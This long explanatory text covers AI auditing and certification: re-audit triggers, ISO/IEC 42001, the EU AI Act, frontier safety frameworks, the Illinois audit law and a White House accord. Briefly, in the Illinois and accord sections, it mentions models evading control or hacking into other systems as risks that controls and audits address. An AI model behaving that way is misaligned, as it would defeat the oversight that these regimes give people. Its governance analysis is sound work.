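Facchini also coded 43 passages from the documents and contracts of six firms. Stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each stated six months but gave about three months' notice for the models in the study. Google announced on October 8 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an audit of 3.7 no longer described what customers got under that name. One person coded the documents with help from a language model, but each passage can be checked against its source.

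Another weakness of the study is that Facchini repeated each September 2026 run at most once, which makes normal variation hard for auditors to judge. Claude's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, which could be a real change or noise.

### Rules for repeating an audit

These results suggest that a pass should lapse when a provider replaces the model, because the auditor never tested the new one. They also suggest keeping an adverse finding open until a retest shows that the problem has gone, because the elite premium survived every replacement. Facchini proposes auditing all of a provider's successive models as a class. That could reveal a lasting bias, but it could not show that the next model meets a numerical limit, because the size of the premium varied so much between models.

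| Trigger | What lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or redirects the model | All passes that rest on tests of the old model | Tests of the model and of the whole product, before the switch if possible |
| Answers shift under the same name | Passes on the affected measures | Those tests, then a search for the cause |
| The company changes a setting or adds a group of users | Passes that depended on the old arrangement | The tests it affects |
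| A serious incident or near miss | The pass for any safeguard that failed | Tests of that safeguard and of similar ones |
| Six months to a year without another trigger | Conclusions on governance and safety culture | Release decisions, interviews and open findings |

The set period is a backstop for changes that nobody noticed. It can't replace the other triggers, even where the law accepts an audit for a fixed time. New York City, for example, accepts audits of hiring tools for a year, but GPT-4.1's pattern of effects changed within a year, and no provider stated a notice period that long.

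To notice when a system has changed but kept its name, the hospital first has to know how much the system's answers normally vary. Suppose the auditor runs the same 1,000 past cases twice on the first day, and 12 rankings differ. If a run a month later differs from the original on 15 cases, that is probably noise, but if it differs on 60, the auditor should repeat the full test. Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting to small changes, and note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new audit. The hospital can still choose its own threshold, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

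Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, record which version answered each request, and keep the exact prompts and scoring rules. The hospital should also have its test cases and scripts ready. With three weeks' notice it could rerun a saved test, but it probably couldn't commission a new audit. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers decides when the model changes, so it can schedule the retest before the change.

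After an incident, the auditor should start with the failure and work back to the earlier report. If nurses act on an old ranking in January, the auditor should first check whether the November repair was ever installed on the ward. If the auditor had closed that finding, somebody else should recheck it, because the original auditor would be investigating their own mistake.

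## Certifying AI management systems and products

The hospital's audit addressed one buyer's questions about one ward. A supplier with 80 hospital customers can't host 80 such audits a year, and a small clinic couldn't pay for one. With certification, one audit against a published standard can serve every customer. Customers usually see a certificate of a page or two instead of the findings, so they need to know who issued it, who supervises the issuer, and what it covers.

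### From standard to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It covers, for example, who approves a release and what happens after a complaint. ISO and the IEC write the standard but do not certify organisations against it.

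A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, partly by watching its auditors at work. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, for example, it named Schellman as the certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another.

Unaccredited firms can sell certificates too. In *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, a press release on ITWeb, the certifier BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI benefits from this warning because it sells accredited certificates, but buyers can easily check for accreditation by looking for the accreditation body's name on the certificate and confirming the accreditation with that body.

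An accredited certificate can still be wrong, because the accreditation body checks only a sample of the certifier's audits and the certifier checks only a sample of the company's records. The company also chooses and pays the certifier, just as industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution.

### How a company gets certified

The certification procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and from ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces both standards' clauses in the checklist it uses to assess certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

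The company begins by writing a statement of applicability. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 safeguards under nine objectives, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. In the statement, the company records which of them it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A company that buys a finished model might leave out the safeguards on preparing training data. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard doesn't mandate specific safeguards, so two certified companies may use quite different ones. The auditor should examine the reasons for each omission, because the statement defines what the certificate covers.

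Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any records, source code or raw data will be off limits. If the auditors need any of the restricted material, the audit can't take place until the company arranges access.

Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the company's AI policy and risk assessment, judge whether the company is ready for a full audit, and warn it about problems that could count against it later. The company then has time to deal with them.

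In stage 2, usually on site, the auditors check whether staff follow the company's own policies and procedures. They interview people, watch work being done and read a sample of records. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*.

Certifiers call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The auditor must link each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to evidence, and may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead. The auditor also may not suggest the cause or a solution, because the certifier would then be checking its own advice at the next visit.

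A nonconformity is major if it affects whether the management system can achieve its purpose. Suppose the triage company's procedure requires an outside reviewer to approve every release. One missing approval among 24 releases would probably be minor, but if nobody had reviewed a release since the spring, that would be major. The certifier must verify that the company has fixed a major nonconformity before granting the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan for fixing it, so a newly certified company may still have known faults.

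Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first due within 12 months of the decision. At each one, the certifier reviews complaints, changes, internal audits, earlier nonconformities and a sample of the safeguards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025, a year after it announced a certificate covering four AI services.

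Renewal requires another audit of the whole management system before the three-year certificate expires. If a major nonconformity is still open on the expiry date, the certificate lapses. If the company doesn't finish the outstanding work within the next six months, it needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

According to NABCB's checklist, a certifier must suspend a company's certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a surveillance audit. Suspensions rarely last more than six months, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. If a supplier ignores a hospital's complaints, the hospital can therefore take them to the certifier, which must consider whether the supplier's management system is working.

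The company must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, but a new version of a model isn't necessarily such a change. The triage company could release a dozen versions between visits without reporting them, provided each went through the same procedure.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Early certificates rested on general rules that had little to do with AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, several months after Anthropic and Amazon had announced theirs. The new standard sets minimum experience for every auditor:

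- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years

The team as a whole must know all the safeguards in the annex, the client's industry and the relevant law. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it. For the triage model, that could mean tracing a patient's absence from the ranking to the specification, which did not cover lost connections.

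One year of work related to AI is probably enough to judge whether a supplier of document-tagging software keeps proper records and follows its release procedure, but it would not prepare anyone to judge whether a frontier developer had designed its tests for dangerous capabilities well. Team leaders may also have little experience of AI audits, because until the end of 2027 they can count audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in place of the AI audits otherwise required.

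The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not outsource the certification audit, or do a client's internal audits under another name. People who have advised a company normally wait two years before auditing it. The certifier can teach a public course on the standard, as long as it offers only generic information. The fee still creates commercial pressure, but the certifier must be able to show that such pressure doesn't compromise its judgement.

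In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) based audit time on the number of people involved in developing and running the client's AI, then adjusted it for other factors. A team of five whose model serves 300 hospitals would therefore be allotted a short audit before any adjustment.

### What one company's certificate covers

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates office work. Its certificate, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), has an unusually detailed scope.

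| Entry | What the certificate covers | What a customer still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Term | October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028 | Whether the yearly audits have taken place |
| Products | The management system behind all AI-based automation products delivered to customers, including AI agents | Which products the auditors sampled |
| Models | The company's own models, and outside models reached through Microsoft, Google and Amazon services | How the outside developers built and tested theirs |
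| Hosting | Amazon and Google cloud systems that the company manages | Whether software on a customer's own servers is included |
| Roles | The company as a provider and as a user of AI | Which safeguards apply to each role |
| Site | Headquarters in San Jose; full inclusion for development, data science and security, restricted inclusion for senior management, legal and customer support | What "restricted" means |
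| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, dated June 4, 2025 | Which of the 38 safeguards the company left out, and why |

The last row matters most because the certificate gives the version of the statement but not its contents, so a customer should ask for the statement itself. The certificate also contains no test results, and a disclaimer makes clear that the company's products are not certified. The company may not put the certification mark on them. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires every certificate to make clear that it doesn't authorise labelling products.

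A company that advertises itself as "ISO 42001 certified" may be certified for its own use of AI or for the AI in its products. Auditdata, a Danish firm, holds a certificate covering its use of AI to help develop software, provide consulting and run internal processes. ServiceNow's published scope covers the AI features in its platform, in its roles as producer and provider.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, lists its certificate on a support page about its commercial products, such as its API, and directs readers elsewhere for its consumer products. Readers should not assume that the certificate covers an unreleased model that staff use internally unless the scope includes it.

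### Sound procedures and unsafe products

A certified company can sell a dangerous product and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose the hospital wants a model that misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks, but the triage company sets its own limit at 5%. The company records its reasons, tests each version, and has a reviewer approve version 4.2, which misses 4.8%. A good auditor might question the limit when reading the risk assessment, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate.

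Company announcements can blur the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Anthropic fairly described its certificate as independent validation of a framework for handling risks, but the elements it listed include rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. The certificate is evidence that the company has a procedure for such testing, not that any particular model passed.

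Defenders of certification can reply that sound procedures make failures easier to find and fix. This is a good argument when the faults are ordinary. If a nurse reports that the screen shows an old ranking, a company with a working management system records the complaint, finds the cause and adds a test to every later release. The certifier can check the following year whether it did so. A less organised supplier might repair the screen for one hospital and ship the same fault to the next. Procedures also carry over to later versions, as Mökander and Floridi argued about AstraZeneca.

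The argument depends on somebody noticing the failure. If a man dies at home after the model ranks him as low priority, his family may never learn that software was involved, and no complaint reaches the company. The argument is also weak where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because the company would learn from it only after the harm was done. The effect of certificates on results is easier to study in industries that have had them for decades.

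### Certifying the product itself

A product certifier examines the product itself, usually under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. For the triage model, it could test version 4.2 on 628 heart-attack cases and allow up to two failures. The certificate could state the version, its settings and the changes that would require a new test.

ISO/IEC allows a product certification scheme to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 management system certificate so that nobody checks the same procedures twice. The product certifier could then spend its time on tests. This seems the best arrangement for the hospital, which needs evidence about both the management system and the product.

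Singapore's AI Verify is one way to test a system directly. The government launched it in 2022 and later released the software as open source. Its original framework has 11 principles, among them transparency, safety, security, accountability and human oversight. A company answers questions about its procedures for all 11 and supplies evidence. The software also runs technical tests for three of them:

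- fairness, for example by comparing error rates between groups
- explainability, by showing which inputs influenced the result most
- robustness, by changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output holds up

Those tests suited models that sort or score data, such as the triage model, better than chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation has since developed other tools for chatbots. AI Verify has no pass marks and issues no certificate, and the company can run it alone. A hospital that receives an AI Verify report would still need to set its own limits and have somebody independent repeat the important tests.

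CertifAIEd, a scheme from the engineers' association IEEE, certifies individual AI systems. A trained assessor examines the system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These criteria don't cover medical accuracy, so a triage model that missed strokes might still do well if it missed them equally often in every patient group and its errors were well documented. A hospital would need a separate test of medical accuracy, its main concern.

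### The EU AI Act's two routes

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass an assessment before it can be sold. The maker has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a safety role in a product that EU law already regulates, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring.

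Most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list don't need approval from a third party. The table gives the rules in the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission; otherwise a notified body |
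| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

When a maker assesses its own AI system, it checks its quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to approve the assessment beforehand, although the authorities can demand the documents later and penalise false claims.

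A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. It reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can examine the training and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the maker's tests, it can run its own. It also returns for periodic audits.

The triage model belongs to two of these groups. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the uses that makers can assess themselves. But EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, which probably includes the triage model. The company would then need a third-party assessment because its product is a medical device, while the maker of a hiring tool, which is also high-risk, would not.

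Lawmakers said they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of the different risks these systems pose. That worry is reasonable because there are few qualified auditors. The limit leaves the makers of most listed systems to interpret the requirements, choose the tests and judge the results themselves.

### New dates and missing standards

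Makers don't yet have to complete either kind of assessment under the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products.

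One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the European standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. If a maker follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the maker meets the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

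The Commission announced on October 19 that the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Parliament briefing described the rest as still in development. A maker can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that it manages quality properly, but not yet that its system is accurate or that its training data are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a company prepare, but it creates no presumption that the company complies, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

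The wording of these standards matters because most makers will apply them without a third party. The forensic DNA standard showed that a loosely worded requirement can demand very little. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about the drafting. Outsiders have a better chance of objecting to a vague clause before it takes effect if they can see who proposed it and what it replaced.

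Further delay to the missing standards would affect makers of biometric systems first. If the standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, the 2024 rules would require these makers to have notified bodies assess their systems, however good their own tests are.

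## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not limit how dangerous a frontier model may be. The closest thing to such a limit is usually the developer's own safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses severe risks and what would lead it to hold a model back. From 2028, these frameworks will be central to compulsory audits in Illinois.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

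In December 2025, staff of the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where it would score 75% compared with a median of 20%. Some companies have already made stronger promises on governance, so their competitors can't easily argue that such promises are impossible.

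Few companies promised independent checks. Seven of the 12 scored 0% for involving internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's. Anthropic also promised an outside review, but of procedure, not outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that the company had tested on time whether its models could help with biological weapons, and that the right executive had signed the decision, without judging whether the tests were hard enough or the decision was right.

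Vague wording would make many of the other promises hard to audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a framework states that the company "may consider" a pause when a model poses a "severe" risk, an auditor who finds that nobody discussed a pause can't record a breach. If the framework instead required the board to decide in writing whether to pause within 14 days of a named test result, the auditor could check whether a written decision existed by the deadline.

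Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. If every developer did that, they could relax their standards together without breaking any promises.

The researchers scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the proposal they based the criteria on. The scores will go out of date as companies revise their frameworks. Some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. An auditor therefore needs the version in force on the day of each decision, not just the latest one on the website.

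### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. Illinois legislators still backed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

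The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The hospital's supplier would be far too small, even if it built its triage product on a covered company's model. A developer whose models all stay under the computing threshold is also exempt, however capable the models are, so more efficient training could take a company out of the law's scope.

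The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A medical model that contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year would fall outside this definition.

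#### What the auditor must examine

Covered companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models internally. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

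The audit required by Illinois SB 315 covers only one section of the act, on frameworks and related disclosures, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as covering the whole act. The duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor who checked only what the act requires could therefore report substantial compliance by a company that had punished a whistleblower.

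The bigger gap is that the act lets the company set the thresholds. A developer that tolerates a great deal of risk can comply if it says so openly and follows its own procedure. The act also penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep phrases like "as appropriate". SaferAI's researchers note a similar uncertainty in California, where a company can be liable for up to $1 million for violating its framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

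#### Access and independence

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take proper notes will struggle to support a finding that the company disputes.

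The act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model. A reluctant company could argue that it only has to give the auditor documents, and the auditor could reply that nobody can tell from documents alone whether senior staff have real authority. They should settle this in the contract. It would be hard for an audit based only on documents to get above the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

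The company chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but auditors of frontier AI are still writing.

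#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the audit provisions don't guarantee them an unredacted one, even if they ask for it. Another section exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some.

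A company that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more than the audit would have cost. It would also get bad publicity and face a higher maximum penalty the next time.

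Under the Illinois act, audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing them. Because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day, the first auditors will have little record of compliance with the Illinois law to examine, although California already requires these companies to publish frameworks. A company could later comply with a federal regime instead, but only if that regime requires independent audits and the state accepts it as equivalent.

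### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California has started by legislating on auditors. Its governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and a companion law, AB 1405, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". It also explains that AB 1405 creates the state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

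These laws could make it easier to find a suitable auditor, but they don't require frontier developers to hire one. The ban's effect will depend on what counts as an audit, since people also use the word loosely for evaluations and red-teaming. If a biologist who tests a model for two weeks has to register, some specialists may turn down the work. If only the lead auditor has to register, unregistered people could still do much of the important work.

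Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for audits, offered suggestions on the wording of the Illinois legislation and testified for the California bills, so its account is sympathetic to them.

### What the EU code asks of outside evaluators

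The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, concentrates on testing the model. Developers whose models pose systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its requirements. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to their own tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to use the model's internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards.

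A developer can skip outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter more than the first.

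The code asks for outside assurance about the company's risk management only where appropriate, and it doesn't require a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows its framework. An evaluator in Europe might therefore find that a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens but never see how the company decided to release it. In Illinois, an auditor could review all the records of such a decision without testing the model.

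### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers the control of models inside the company. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
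- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems are fixed

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. The companies being audited thus had a large part in writing the terms.

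#### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

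On this timetable, companies may hire auditors a month before they have settled the standards to audit against. That could help if the auditors can object to requirements that nobody could check, but it could also let a company choose its auditor before writing standards that suit them both. What the audits will cover is also unsettled. The companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor.

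There is also no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet every existing deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and holding its board meeting in January, even if no auditor had examined anything. A board that wants more could ask the auditor at that first meeting for a work plan, a list of any access the company has refused, and the date of the first report.

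The accord names no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. Trump also expects the companies to police each other. They can do that only if they learn of each other's failures, but nobody has yet announced a duty to publish the auditors' reports or share them with the other signatories.

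The promises could still become legally binding. According to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company could also make them binding on itself by writing the four layers into its published framework, because Illinois could then penalise it from 2028 for failing to follow them.

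### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Criteria | Access | Auditor | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's own procedures, if it promises a review | The company decides | The company chooses | The company decides | None for a poor review; state penalties for breaking the framework, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Illinois act | The section on frameworks and disclosures, including compliance with the company's own framework | Materials "reasonably necessary", with limits on copying and notes | The company chooses and pays; no financial interest or payment by result | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
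| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups will set standards | Depends on the contract, as there is no duty to have an audit | Must be on the state register | A register of auditors | Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct audits |
| EU code of practice | Tests for systemic risks | Enough for the tests, sometimes including a version with few safeguards | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
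| White House accord | The company's internal controls; minimum standards due by January 31, 2027 | No terms announced | An external auditor or evaluator, hired by December 31, 2026 | No duty announced | None named |

The Illinois act requires a company to publish its audit report but doesn't separately require it to carry out the auditor's recommendations. Under the White House accord, a board committee must make sure that problems are fixed, but outsiders may never learn what the problems were. Casper and colleagues found that the public can rarely tell whether a developer has acted on an adverse evaluation, and neither regime would fully solve that problem alone. A signatory to the accord could do much to solve it by publishing its findings in the form Illinois requires, along with the board's decision on each.

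### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits can point out that companies are most tempted to break a voluntary promise when keeping it matters most. A developer that is two months behind a rival, for example, has a strong reason to shorten its audit or narrow the scope. A law also reaches companies that would never volunteer. SaferAI's study included frameworks from Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, but none of the three signed the accord. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

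The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that stake their reputations on a company's accounts, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron. The example also shows the limits of relying on reputation, because Andersen was ruined only after the fraud had come to light, when investors had already lost their money. An AI auditor might approve weak safeguards for years without an incident to expose the mistake. Accountants also have detailed rules for correct accounts, so their errors are easier to demonstrate.

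OpenAI has endorsed using the approach common to California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, so this endorsement doesn't establish that OpenAI wants them to be compulsory.

Speed is the best argument for voluntary audits. The accord's signatories gave themselves three months to hire an auditor, whereas the first compulsory audits in Illinois come nearly 18 months after the governor signed the act. Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change when a test stops working. A willing company can also offer more access than a law would require. Anthropic, for example, has given METR staff company equipment and office space, while the Illinois act guarantees an auditor only the necessary materials.

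Mandatory audits can also make a company less candid. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. A company that follows this advice might send sensitive discussions through its lawyers, and its engineers might put fewer doubts in writing. Cooley has a reason to stress the danger because it sells advice on such matters, but companies do have an incentive to be less open. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than a fault that the company finds, reports and fixes.

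Voluntary audits seem a good way to work out methods in 2027, but the public learns nothing from them about a developer that refuses one. If the accord's auditors publish how they worked and what access they needed, Illinois will have something closer to an accepted standard when its compulsory audits begin. Otherwise, the first auditors there will have to work out almost all of their methods themselves.

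### Can audits make unsafe development look acceptable?

Another objection to both kinds of audit is that auditors usually check whether a company follows its procedures for building a powerful model, not whether anyone should build it. If nobody yet knows how to control such a model, a report of "substantial compliance" could reassure investors and politicians about something that remains very dangerous. On this view, even an honest and competent audit can do harm by making the development of such models look normal.

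The accord gives this objection some support. Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, presented it as self-policing, and Duball describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. If members of Congress treat the hiring of six auditors as a reason to put off a law, the accord could reduce oversight even if each auditor does good work. Zuckerberg described the accord as only a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Compulsory audits could be part of the regulation he wants, but they would not replace the other measures.

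However, frontier developers were building these models before anyone audited them, and refusing to audit would not stop them. Audits can also give critics evidence they would otherwise lack. In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, a finding that was more useful to a sceptical legislator than a general suspicion of the company.

The objection that audits give false reassurance is strongest where the auditor cannot fail a company for leaving too much risk. Illinois law, for example, sets no limit on risk for the auditor to apply. An adverse finding does not automatically stop a release under any of these regimes, although the European Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act. Auditors can prevent some of the false reassurance by stating on the first page of their report that they checked compliance with the company's own framework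 and did not judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Lawmakers could go further and let a regulator delay a release until the company has fixed a critical finding and the auditor has tested the fix.

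## Evidence from audits of AI systems

The Illinois act is based on the assumption that developers who face an audit will build safer systems. Audits of frontier developers are too recent to test this, so most of the evidence comes from audits of older and simpler AI, such as software that labels faces or ranks job applicants.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known audit dates from 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Their results apply to the software of that time, not to face analysis today.

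*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies faces by gender, using photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. Nearly half of them had darker skin, whereas existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 86% of one collection. Microsoft's product got the gender wrong for 6.3% of all the faces, but for 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

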